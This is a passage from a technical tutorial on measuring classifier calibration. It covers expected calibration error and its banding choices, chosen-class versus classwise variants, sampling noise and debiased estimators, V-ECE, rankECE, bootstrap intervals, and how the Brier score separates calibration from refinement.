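The classifier is right in 775 cases, so its accuracy is 0.775. Its ECE is 0.0715, which means that if we pick a case at random, the mean confidence and accuracy of its band differ by about 7 percentage points on average.

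The same figure can be read as a count of verdicts. In the top band, a mean confidence of 0.96 implies 432 correct verdicts, but only 387 are correct, 45 too few. The other bands, from the bottom up, are off by 5, 1, 4.5 and 16 verdicts. The gaps in all five bands add up to 71.5 verdicts per 1,000 cases.

An ECE of 7 points does not mean that 7% of the verdicts are wrong (22.5% are), or that every confidence is off by 7 points. It also does not show whether the confidences are too high or too low.

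With a single band for all the cases, the expected calibration error falls to 0.0595, the difference between the overall mean confidence of 0.8345 and the accuracy of 0.775. It falls because the two lowest bands have 6 more correct verdicts than their confidence implies, which offsets part of the shortfall of 65.5 in the other three. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, calls single-band measures crude because they can be zero when large errors cancel.

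### Choosing the bands

Equal-width bands divide the confidence scale into intervals of the same size. They are easy to explain, and each band covers the same range for every classifier, but most cases tend to fall into a few of them. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, tested an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found nearly 92% of the cases in the highest of ten bands. Some bands may also be empty because no case can fall into them. In a two-class problem, the chosen class never has a probability below 50%, so ten equal-width bands from 0 to 1 amount to the five in the table.

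Equal-count bands each contain the same number of cases. In the worked example, five such bands would merge the two lowest rows and spread the 450 most confident verdicts over three bands, so each gap would be calculated from 200 cases. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared the two schemes on simulated data modelled on image networks and found equal-count bands generally less biased. However, as Lane points out, an equal-count band can be very wide where cases are sparse, and it may then hide changes in accuracy. The band edges also differ between classifiers.

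The choice between the two kinds of band matters most when many cases share the same few confidence values, as they do when language models state their confidence in round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed ECE with ten bands of each kind on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, the two ECE values differed by up to 0.037, half the ECE in the worked example. On a scale from 0 to 20, the difference was typically below 0.01.

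Band edges also matter when confidences are round numbers. Guo and colleagues include the upper edge in each band, so with ten bands a confidence of exactly 0.8 falls in the band from 0.7 to 0.8. Gupta and Ramdas include the lower edge instead, which puts it in the band from 0.8 to 0.9. If a classifier outputs only a few distinct values, treating each value as its own band is simpler.

Using too few bands hides errors. Merging two neighbouring bands leaves ECE unchanged if their gaps have the same sign and lowers it if the signs differ. In the worked example, merging the 0.60s with the 0.70s lowers ECE from 0.0715 to 0.0695. If each case had its own band instead, the gap would be 1 minus the confidence for every correct verdict and the confidence itself for every wrong one. ECE would rise to about 0.29 (if right and wrong verdicts within a row have the same mean confidence), but most of that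 would be chance, because a single verdict can only be right or wrong.

Ten or 15 bands are common. Lane describes an experiment that chose the number by cross-validation, which tests how well each option predicts cases left out of the fit. The best number was 14 with 5,000 cases, but it changes with the number of cases.

Another option is to choose the number of bands from the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) used the sweep method, which adds bands for as long as accuracy rises from each band to the next. This is reasonable if accuracy rises with confidence, but a combined classifier can break that assumption, for instance when most of its highest confidences come from a faulty source.

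Equal-count bands are a sensible default for a classifier with many high confidences, and reporting the equal-width ECE as well allows comparison with other papers. The calculation is also worth repeating with different numbers of bands. Gupta and Ramdas plotted ECE for every number from 5 to 25. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) varied the number for clinical-condition classifiers, some of which combined several kinds of data. Overall ECE changed moderately, but the error for the positive class (patients with the condition) stayed well above the error for the negative class every time, so that finding doesn't depend on one choice of bands.

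### Absolute, squared and maximum gaps

ECE belongs to a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to large gaps. Lane gives the general formula

error = (share₁ × |gap₁|ᵖ + … + shareₖ × |gapₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where shareₖ is the band's share of the cases. With p = 1 this is ECE. With p = 2 it is the root-mean-square calibration error, which for the worked example is

√(0.10 × 0.05² + 0.10 × 0.01² + 0.15 × 0.03² + 0.20 × 0.08² + 0.45 × 0.10²) = √0.006175 = 0.079.

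Squaring makes the largest gaps count for more. The top band contributes 63% of ECE but 73% of the sum under the square root. Squaring suits applications where one error of 10 points does more harm than two of 5. Lane also cites tests on synthetic data in which the squared version detected miscalibration more often than the absolute one. Absolute gaps are easier to interpret, as an average distance in percentage points. For the same cases and bands, the root-mean-square error is never smaller than ECE, so comparing one classifier's ECE with another's root-mean-square error favours the first.

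As p grows without limit, the formula approaches the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, which is 0.10 in the worked example. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters more than the average, but a single case can determine it. If one of the wrong verdicts in the top band had a confidence of 0.99 and were placed in a band of its own, the maximum would rise from 0.10 to 0.99, while ECE would stay at 0.0715. *Socrates Loss* (2026) and *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) leave the measure out for this reason. The measure is more useful when each band has a minimum number of cases.

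Weighting by the number of cases also matters, because without it a band with two cases would count as much as one with 450. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a simpler "calibration error" that adds the absolute gaps without weights, which gives 0.27 for the worked example.

### The chosen class and the positive class

In two-class problems, papers use the name ECE for two measures. One compares confidence in the chosen class with accuracy, as in the worked example. The other compares the predicted probability of a fixed positive class, such as "ill", with the share of cases that belong to that class.

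Suppose a classifier gives 100 patients an 80% probability of illness, and 70 of them are ill. It gives another 100 patients a 20% probability, and 10 of them are ill. Both probabilities are 10 percentage points too high, so the expected calibration error (ECE) for the positive class is 0.10. The ECE for the chosen class is different. The classifier chooses "ill" for the first group and "not ill" for the second, both with 80% confidence. It is right about 70 patients in the first group and 90 in the second, which is 80% of all 200, so the ECE for the chosen class is 0.

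The chosen-class measure puts patients with a 20% probability of illness in the same band as those with 80%. The classifier is overconfident when it predicts "ill" and underconfident when it predicts "healthy", and the two errors cancel. If the bands mirror each other around 50%, the chosen-class ECE is never larger than the positive-class ECE, but it can be much smaller. The example also contradicts the statement, made by Silva Filho and colleagues and in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019), that the different definitions of perfect calibration are equivalent for two classes.

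The term "expected calibration error" (ECE) has been ambiguous almost since it was introduced. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) defined it a year before the paper that most authors cite, using ten bands and the probability of the positive class. Guo and colleagues later used the same name for a measure based on the probability of the chosen class. The word "accuracy" is also ambiguous, since in *Can we trust our models?* (2026) the "accuracy" of a band is its share of positive cases, whatever class the classifier chose.

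Comparing the accuracy of the chosen class with the probability of the positive class gives a meaningless result, but the banded formula printed in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) does this. Suppose a classifier gives each patient in a group a 10% probability of illness, and 10% of them are ill. It calls them all healthy and is right 90% of the time, so the formula would give a gap of 80 percentage points even though the probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

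The positive-class version is better when a decision depends on the probability of a specific event, for example when a hospital treats everyone whose risk exceeds a threshold. The chosen-class version is suitable for deciding which verdicts to review. Neither version can be computed from the other's band table. The 1,000-case table, for example, doesn't record which class the classifier chose.

### Three or more classes

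The chosen-class formula works unchanged for any number of classes. The result has several names, including top-label ECE and confidence-ECE. To see what it can miss, suppose a classifier sorts 200 patients into viral pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia and healthy.

| Probabilities given (viral, bacterial, healthy) | Patients | Viral | Bacterial | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
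| 20%, 60%, 20% | 100 | 10 | 80 | 10 |

Every verdict has 60% confidence, and 120 of the 200 are right, so the top-label ECE is 0. But "viral" verdicts are right only 40% of the time, and "bacterial" verdicts 80%.

Classwise ECE detects this by treating each class in turn as the positive class, computing the ECE for that class, and averaging the results. When the classifier gives viral pneumonia a probability of 60%, the true share is 40%, and when it gives 20%, the true share is 10%. The gaps of 20 and 10 points average to an ECE of 0.15. Bacterial pneumonia also has an ECE of 0.15, because its true shares are 30% and 80% when the classifier gives 20% and 60%. The probability of "healthy" is always 20%, which matches its overall share, so its ECE is 0. The classwise ECE is the average of the three, 0.10.

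Gupta and Ramdas propose a measure between the two. They keep only the chosen class but compute a separate gap for each class the classifier can choose. In the pneumonia example both gaps are 20 points, so the result is 0.20. They argue that a patient always hears the diagnosis along with the confidence, and wants to know how often that diagnosis is right at that confidence. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of their image network in the 50–60% band almost exactly matched its mean confidence of 54.5%. Within that band, however, the network was right about 20% of the time when it chose one class and about 90% when it chose another. Across four networks, their measure was often two to three times the ordinary one. Gupta and Ramdas call their measure top-label ECE, a name that other papers use for the ordinary measure.

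The strictest condition is full-vector calibration, introduced earlier as multiclass calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed a classifier that passes both the top-label and the classwise test but fails this one. It always outputs 10%, 30% and 60% in one of the six possible orders. When it assigns those probabilities to the three classes in that order, the classes actually occur 20%, 20% and 60% of the time. Other orders have errors in the opposite direction, so the errors cancel when each class is checked separately. Such errors could matter in a self-driving car whose classifier assigns a 90% probability to an empty road, because the car might react differently to a 10% chance of a person and a 10% chance of an animal.

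Full-vector calibration is hard to measure because the bands must cover every combination of probabilities, and most combinations contain few cases or none. Gupta and Ramdas consider it infeasible to verify even with only four or five classes. Merging classes can reduce this problem. For example, Vaicenavicius and colleagues sorted the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into three groups and examined the three group probabilities together.

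For most combined classifiers, classwise ECE is worth reporting alongside top-label ECE, especially if different classes lead to different actions. It becomes less informative with hundreds of classes, because most of the probabilities are close to 0 and their tiny gaps dominate the average. Lane describes a variant that skips probabilities below a threshold, such as 1%. The top-label and classwise figures are not interchangeable; for one set of 30 predictions in three classes, Silva Filho and colleagues calculated a top-label ECE of 0.21 and a classwise ECE of 0.18.

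### What to report with an ECE

Two ECE values are comparable only if they measure the same thing in the same way. A report should therefore state:

- the event (chosen class, positive class or each class in turn), with the rule for ties and, for free-text answers, the rule for marking them correct
- the probability it scored, including which sources were available and whether any recalibration came first
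- the number and origin of the test cases, the share of each class, and how the analyst kept them apart from the fitting data
- the type and number of bands, their range, and which band a value on an edge belongs to
- whether the gaps are absolute or squared, and how the bands are weighted
- for classwise ECE, any threshold, and whether the figure is an average or a total over the classes.

Calibration error can be summed or averaged over classes. Huang and colleagues report both, and with 100 classes the total is 100 times the average. The number of test cases also matters, because ECE estimates for the same classifier tend to be higher on small test sets. A report of ECE should include accuracy, since a classifier can have a low ECE and still be of little use.

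If the test data come in several parts, the report should say whether the analyst pooled them. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* tested an image classifier on tissue samples from several medical centres. It used 15 equal-count bands, calculated ECE separately for each held-out part, and averaged the results. Pooling parts with different rates of cancer could have let overestimates in one cancel underestimates in another.

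For the worked example, a full statement might read: "The ECE for the chosen class is 0.0715, calculated from absolute gaps weighted by number of cases, using ten equal-width bands from 0 to 1 (five of them empty) and 1,000 held-out cases. Accuracy is 0.775." Publishing the band table as well lets readers calculate the root-mean-square and maximum errors, or merge bands to match those in another paper.

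## Checking how reliable the estimate is

A second set of 1,000 cases scored by the same classifier would give a different band table and a different expected calibration error (ECE). Before acting on an ECE of 0.0715, an analyst needs to know how far it could be from the true figure, and in which direction.

### Two opposite errors

Sampling noise tends to push a banded ECE up. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 100 verdicts with 80% confidence. In one sample 84 may be correct, and in another 76. The signed gaps of +0.04 and −0.04 average to zero, but ECE uses absolute gaps, so it is 0.04 both times. This upward bias matters most for classifiers that are nearly calibrated. If a band has a true gap of 0.10 and the noise is about 0.02, the noise raises the measured gap in some samples and lowers it in others, so the average stays near 0.10.

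Averaging within bands lowers ECE. Suppose half the cases in the 80–89% band have 82% confidence and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have 88% confidence and are right 78% of the time. The band's mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so its gap is zero, although every confidence in it is off by 10 points. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that without sampling noise, a banded calibration error never exceeds the true one. It also shows that for any choice of bands, a classifier can have a banded error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

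They then tested a recalibrated image network on 25,000 photographs. Its root-mean-square calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bands and at least twice as high with finer bands. Noise may explain part of that rise, because finer bands contain fewer cases. The number of bands is therefore a compromise between detail and noise. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that the number of bands that gives the least biased estimate grows with the sample size.

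### The noise floor

The noise floor is the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get on a test set of a given size. In a band with n cases and confidence p, such a classifier's accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the variation is roughly normal, the average absolute gap is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. A band with n of the N cases therefore contributes about

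(n/N) × 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the 1,000-case table, this gives:

| Confidence band | Cases | Mean confidence | Standard deviation of accuracy | Contribution to the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.004 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 450 | 0.96 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
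| Total | 1,000 | | | 0.019 |

With 100 cases in the same proportions, every standard deviation is √10 times as large, and the floor rises to about 0.06. An ECE of 0.05 on 100 cases is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated classifier would have a higher ECE on average. The ECE of 0.0715 on 1,000 cases does suggest miscalibration, since a calibrated classifier with these confidences would exceed about 0.03 on only 5% of test sets of that size.

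With bands of equal size, the floor is proportional to the square root of the ratio of bands to cases, so quadrupling the number of cases halves it and quadrupling the number of bands doubles it. It is also lower for classifiers with confidences near 100%, where p(1 − p) is small.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, derived the average squared ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would show on a finite sample. If its probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and grouped into k equal-width bands, this average is close to k/(6N), where N is the number of cases. With ten bands and 1,000 cases, it is 0.0017, which is a root-mean-square error of 0.041.

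### Testing for miscalibration

The formula gives only an average. To test a particular ECE, an analyst can simulate a calibrated classifier with the same confidences:

1. Keep the confidence of every test case, but replace its outcome with a random draw that is "correct" with a probability equal to that confidence.
2. Compute ECE with the same bands as before.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
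4. Count the share of simulated ECEs that are at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value, and a small one is evidence of miscalibration.

This is a simple form of what Lane calls consistency resampling. It works for the chosen class or a single positive class. Lane reports that ECE tests of this kind were unreliable for the whole list of class probabilities, and became less reliable as the number of classes grew.

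The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, long popular in medicine, can be more sensitive to miscalibration than ECE. It compares each band's gap with the noise expected in that band, by adding up n × gap²/(p(1 − p)) over the bands. If the 1,000-case table came from only 100 cases, its ECE of 0.0715 would be barely above the noise floor of 0.06. But the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic would be 12.9, above the 11.1 that a calibrated classifier exceeds 5% of the time with five bands of held-out cases. The evidence comes from the top band, where 45 verdicts with 96% confidence include about six errors instead of the expected two or so. The 11.1 threshold is rough when so few errors are expected, and Lane puts the sample size for satisfactory power at 400 or more.

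No real classifier is perfectly calibrated, so with a very large test set, a significance test will find nearly all of them miscalibrated, including those whose errors are too small to matter. Reports should therefore give an estimate of the error's size along with the p-value.

### How many cases are enough

Lane states that reliable detection takes at least 500 cases for a calibration error of 10% and 10,000 for an error of 2%. Both figures come from one simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, with these conditions:

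- The predicted probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1.
- The true frequency of the event was the predicted probability raised to some power, so the probabilities were too high everywhere or too low everywhere.
- The error was the root-mean-square version, not ordinary ECE.
- The test was allowed to raise a false alarm for 5% of calibrated classifiers.

The original wording is also more cautious. With fewer than 500 cases, an error must exceed 10% to be detected reliably, and detecting an error of 2% takes more than 10,000 cases. Lane applies these figures to two improved estimators, the sweep method and the debiased estimator, but this simulation compared the sweep method with standard equal-width ECE and did not include the debiased estimator.

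The two figures fit the square-root rule. An error one-fifth as large should take 25 times as many cases, and 25 × 500 is 12,500. The rule carries over to other classifiers better than the figures do. A classifier with most of its confidences near 100% has less noise than the simulated one and may need fewer cases. One that is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others may need more, because these errors can cancel out within wide bands. The required number of cases applies to each ECE separately, so a hospital group that wants an ECE for each of five sites needs enough cases at every site.

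For small test sets, Lane recommends also reporting the square root of the Brier score, which changes less with sample size and is an upper bound on the calibration error. The bound can be very loose. For the 1,000-case table, the bound is about 0.42, while the root-mean-square calibration error is 0.079.

### Why ECE can jump

Suppose a classifier gives 200 patients a confidence of exactly 80%. It is correct for 90 of the first 100 and 70 of the second 100, so its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is 0. Adding another source with a tiny weight then raises the confidence for the first group to 80.1% and lowers it for the second to 79.9%. If a band edge lies at 80%, the groups fall into separate bands with gaps of +0.099 and −0.099, and ECE jumps from 0 to 0.099 even though each confidence changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

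ECE would have stayed at 0 if one band had run from 75% to 85%, so the jump depends partly on the choice of bands. But the theoretical ECE, which compares accuracy with each exact confidence value, also jumps to 0.099, because the new source separates two groups that previously shared one value.

With fixed bands and the usual weighting, moving one case across a band edge changes ECE by less than 2/N, or 0.002 with 1,000 cases. Lane's warning that a small change to a single confidence can have a large effect on ECE therefore doesn't apply under these conditions. Large jumps happen when many cases move together. Combined classifiers are prone to this if their sources produce only a few distinct values. Recomputing ECE with slightly shifted band edges will reveal the problem.

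### Correcting the banded estimate

Subtracting the whole noise floor from an ECE would correct too much, because noise adds little where the true gaps are large. Debiased estimators subtract only what noise is likely to have added. For the squared error, Kumar and colleagues used a formula from weather forecasting:

squared error ≈ sum over bands of share × (gap² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/(n − 1)).

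The subtracted term estimates the variance of the band's accuracy. In the 1,000-case table, the correction lowers the root-mean-square error from 0.079 to 0.072.

Absolute gaps have no such simple formula, but the analyst can use simulation instead. For each band, the analyst draws a new accuracy from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy, with a standard deviation based on the number of cases in the band. The average ECE over many draws is higher than the observed ECE, and the excess is an estimate of how much noise has raised the observed value. For the table, the average is about 0.076, which is 0.005 above the observed 0.0715. Subtracting that excess from the observed ECE gives 0.067.

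Kumar and colleagues proved that the debiased estimate of squared calibration error needs far fewer cases than the uncorrected one. With k bands, the number of cases needed to come within half of the true squared error grows roughly in proportion to √k, whereas their bound for the uncorrected estimator grows with k. The proof applies to classifiers that output only k distinct values, none of them too rare. They also offered a correction for ordinary ECE, but without a guarantee. No correction of this kind recovers gaps hidden inside a band. Debiased estimates can be negative, which means only that the observed gaps are smaller than noise would typically produce.

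The sweep method instead limits noise by restricting the number of bands, adding more only while accuracy keeps rising from one band to the next. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* tested it on simulated data modelled on ten sets of image-network outputs. With equal-count bands, its average absolute bias was 31% lower than that of the debiased estimator. On the real outputs, it picked the best of three recalibration methods in seven of ten cases, compared with three for standard ECE. However, all the simulated data met the method's assumption that accuracy rises with confidence. The debiased estimator is the safer choice where a combined classifier may break that assumption, and it also had less bias for perfectly calibrated classifiers.

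### Fitting a curve instead of bands

Another approach is to fit a calibration map to the test cases. The map is a curve that gives the estimated accuracy at each confidence, and the calibration error is the average distance between the curve and the confidences. Lane describes work by Kängsepp and colleagues, who showed that standard ECE is a special case in which the map consists of separate pieces, each with a slope of 1. They used cross-validation to choose the map's complexity, and with 5,000 cases, three straight segments were best.

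No method was best overall in their tests. Segmented lines gave the best reliability diagrams. The best estimates of the error came from either ECE with 15 equal-count bands or a smooth curve called beta calibration, depending on the task. Like narrow bands, a flexible curve can follow the noise in the cases used to fit it, which makes the estimated error too high.

Kernel methods estimate accuracy at each confidence level from nearby cases, giving closer cases more weight. The result depends on the kernel width, which sets the range of confidences that count as nearby. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, one kernel estimator had the least bias of any estimator tested for perfectly calibrated classifiers but by far the most for realistic ones.

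Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE sets the width automatically. As Lane explains, each verdict has a residual, which is 1 minus the confidence if the verdict is correct and the negative of the confidence if it is wrong. Smooth ECE smooths these residuals along the confidence scale with a bell-shaped kernel and averages the absolute values of the result. A binary search finds the kernel width that equals the resulting smooth ECE. Small changes in confidence then cause only small changes in the result. In the example with 200 patients, smooth ECE rises from 0 to only about 0.01.

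However, smooth ECE measures a different quantity from the theoretical ECE. Errors in opposite directions at neighbouring confidences partly cancel, so smooth ECE can be well below the theoretical value, as it is in that example. Its diagrams also do not show sharpness, and *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that this made two recalibration methods harder to compare. Some studies replace the automatic width, so the widths are worth checking before comparing curves from different papers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), for example, used a fixed width of 0.05 in its diagrams for language models.

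### V-ECE

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit the calibration map on some cases and measure the error on others. With five-fold cross-validation, they fit a map to four-fifths of the cases and apply it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until every case has been held out once. For ordinary ECE, the map only has to predict whether each held-out confidence is too low or too high. If the prediction is "too low", the case contributes its outcome (1 or 0) minus its confidence; if "too high", it contributes its confidence minus its outcome. The estimate is the average contribution.

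Suppose verdicts with 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, and the map correctly indicates that 90% is too high. Each correct verdict contributes 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and each wrong one 0.9, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.10, the true gap. If the map wrongly indicated that 90% was too low, the average would be −0.10. Mistakes in the map can therefore only lower the expected result, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true calibration error. A single estimate can still be too high by chance, and setting negative estimates to zero, as Berta and colleagues do, raises the average slightly.

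They tested the method on the outputs of 176 two-class classifiers, each with 915 to 10,177 test cases. So that they would know the true error, they fitted a calibration map to separate data and drew new outcomes from it. For ordinary ECE, V-ECE was more accurate than 11 of the 15 other estimators, including smooth ECE. It was statistically tied with three, including plain banded ECE with 15 equal-count bands, and slightly less accurate than a variant of itself that uses beta calibration. Its median estimate was 84% of the true error. V-ECE and its variants overestimated the error in 13–34% of the tests, while most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases did so in 69–98%.

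These results do not justify replacing equal-count ECE for every two-class problem, especially since methods that fit and measure on the same cases ranked classifiers by ECE more accurately. V-ECE is more useful when a builder wants an estimate that is unlikely to exaggerate the error, or needs to check the full list of probabilities for several classes. On 168 multiclass classifiers, it was the most accurate of five estimators for all three error measures tested. Even there, it recovered only about 72% of the absolute error and 30% of the squared error at the median, so a low V-ECE is weaker evidence of good calibration than a high one is of bad calibration.

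### rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber avoid both bands and fitted curves. They sort the cases by the predicted probability p of the positive class, with outcomes Y of 1 or 0, and multiply the residuals of each pair of neighbours:

rankECE = (1/N) × sum of (Yᵢ − pᵢ) × (Yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁).

Neighbouring predictions have almost the same probability, so the true gap between predicted probability and actual frequency is usually almost the same for both. Multiplying their residuals (outcome minus predicted probability) gives roughly the square of that gap on average, because their random errors are independent and average out. For example, if events with a predicted probability of 80% happen 70% of the time, each residual averages −0.1 and the product averages 0.01. The average product estimates the squared calibration error, and its square root corresponds to the root-mean-square calibration error.

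On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/N, where V is the total amount by which the true gap rises and falls along the probability scale. If the gap is smooth, this shortfall soon becomes negligible as N grows. Some such condition on the gap is unavoidable, because the true frequency could otherwise rise and fall between the observed probabilities. Chatterjee and Barber adapt an earlier proof that, without such a condition, no estimator can be accurate for every classifier with continuous probabilities, however many cases it uses.

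One comparison of rankECE with uncorrected banded estimates used four pretrained sentiment models and samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews. RankECE was consistently closer to the reference value, a debiased banded estimate from 50,000 reviews, while the uncorrected estimates depended heavily on the number of bands. The comparison did not include debiased estimates on the smaller samples, so it shows that rankECE has an advantage over the usual calculation but does not show whether it has one over the debiased version.

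RankECE also provides a quick test of calibration. If the classifier is calibrated, RankECE multiplied by √N and divided by the square root of the average of p²(1 − p)² approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a scaled value above 1.645 is evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level. In simulations, this test was about as powerful as a much slower kernel test. The basic formula assumes that no two cases have the same probability, so classifiers that output round numbers need Chatterjee and Barber's extended version.

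### Intervals and comparisons

A bootstrap shows how much an ECE might vary between test sets. For a combined classifier, each case should stay whole:

1. Put each case in one row, with all its source outputs, the combined confidence and the true class.
2. Draw N rows at random with replacement, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Compute ECE from the drawn rows, with the same rule for the bands.
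4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and find the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

When resampling, the analyst should keep each case's outputs from all sources together, because drawing them separately would destroy the overlap between sources. If several cases come from one patient, the analyst should draw whole patients. The combining weights stay fixed when the analyst is assessing one finished classifier. To assess the method of building it, the analyst should also draw new fitting data and refit the weights in each repetition.

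The bootstrap adds a second round of sampling noise, so its ECEs are too high on average. For the 1,000-case table, they would centre on about 0.076, and the middle 95% would run from roughly 0.054 to 0.099. Subtracting each limit from twice the original ECE corrects for this and gives an interval from about 0.044 to 0.089. When calibration is nearly perfect, this correction becomes unreliable, and the simulation test described above is a better way to decide whether there is any calibration error.

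The analyst should compare two classifiers on the same cases, computing both ECEs from the same drawn cases in each repetition and recording the difference. Suppose the ECEs are 0.07 and 0.05, each with a standard error of 0.012. On separate test sets, the difference of 0.02 would have a standard error of 0.017 and could easily be due to chance. On shared cases, the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.008, and 0.02 becomes fairly strong evidence of a real difference.

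Noise can still make the difference in a paired comparison look too small, because it inflates the ECE of the better-calibrated classifier more. Debiasing both estimates within each repetition reduces this problem.

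## What a low calibration error can hide

More test cases make an estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) less noisy, but they don't reveal every fault. A classifier can have a true ECE of 0 even when its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones, or when its calibration errors in different groups of cases cancel out.

### Confidence without information

A classifier that always outputs the base rate is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. With three or more classes, it satisfies even full-vector calibration. This classifier is easy to detect because it gives every patient the same prediction.

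A subtler trick lowers ECE without changing any verdicts. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, replacing every confidence with 90% reduces its ECE to 0 and leaves its accuracy unchanged. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge tried this on a vision transformer that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 photographs, used that number as the confidence of every verdict, and tested the result on another 40,000. For comparison, they applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a network's raw scores by one fitted number.

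| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence for every verdict | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

The constant confidence is the best of the three when judged by accuracy and ECE. But it doesn't help decide which photographs to recheck, and it has the worst log loss and Brier score. The increase in log loss is partly due to Chidambaram and Ge splitting the remaining 15% equally among the 999 classes that the network did not choose.

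Few builders would do this on purpose, but a milder version, which flattens the confidences while improving ECE, would go unnoticed in a paper that reports only accuracy and ECE. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only those two metrics, including early studies of language models. They don't dispute those papers' findings, but they ask new work to report log loss or the Brier score as well.

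Another check is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Applied to confidence, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant confidence scores 0.5. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.085 and an AUROC of 0.69 for GPT-5.5, which judged each answer option of 1,000 medical questions and stated its confidence. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have had a lower ECE but would not have shown which verdicts were doubtful.

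### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score detects uninformative confidence because it measures more than calibration. In a two-class problem, it is the mean of (p − Y)², where p is the stated probability of an event and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take all the cases with the same p, and let f be the share of them in which the event happens. A share f of these cases scores (1 − p)² and the rest score p², so their mean score is

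f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The term (p − f)² is the squared calibration gap. The term f(1 − f) does not contain p, so stating a different number for the group cannot reduce it. It is small when f is close to 0 or 1, which means that the classifier has gathered cases with nearly certain outcomes. Averaging both terms over all cases gives

Brier score = calibration + refinement,

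where lower is better for both parts.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the verdicts are right for 98% of 800 patients and 58% of the other 200. The table compares four classifiers that give these verdicts but report different confidences.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% for the 800, 58% for the 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.0644 | 0.0644 |
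| 99% for the 800, 70% for the 200 | 0.032 | 0.0030 | 0.0644 | 0.0674 |
| 90% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 99% for everyone | 0.090 | 0.0081 | 0.0900 | 0.0981 |

The classifier that reports 99% and 70% is overconfident, but its Brier score is much better than that of the perfectly calibrated classifier that reports 90% for everyone. It is also easy to repair, because relabelling 99% as 98% and 70% as 58% produces the best classifier in the table. Relabelling cannot recover the two groups from a classifier that gives every patient the same confidence.

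If every case in the 1,000-case table from the ECE calculation had its band's mean confidence, the Brier score would be 0.1725, with a calibration part of 0.0062 and a refinement part of 0.1663. A constant confidence of 77.5%, the classifier's accuracy, would score 0.1744, so the classifier's varied confidences are barely better than a constant until someone recalibrates them.

The split of the Brier score into calibration and refinement depends on the event, although the total does not. In an earlier example, a classifier's probabilities of illness were all 10 percentage points too high, yet its chosen-class ECE was 0. Its Brier score was 0.16. For the event "the patient is ill", calibration contributes 0.01 and refinement 0.15. For "the verdict is correct", calibration contributes 0 and refinement 0.16, because the error that chosen-class calibration misses is counted as worse refinement.

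### Calibration loss or ECE

The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, stating a probability of q gives an expected Brier score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest at q = 0.7. The expected mean absolute error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a forecaster can improve the expected score by exaggerating. Lane considers mean absolute error almost never worth reporting.

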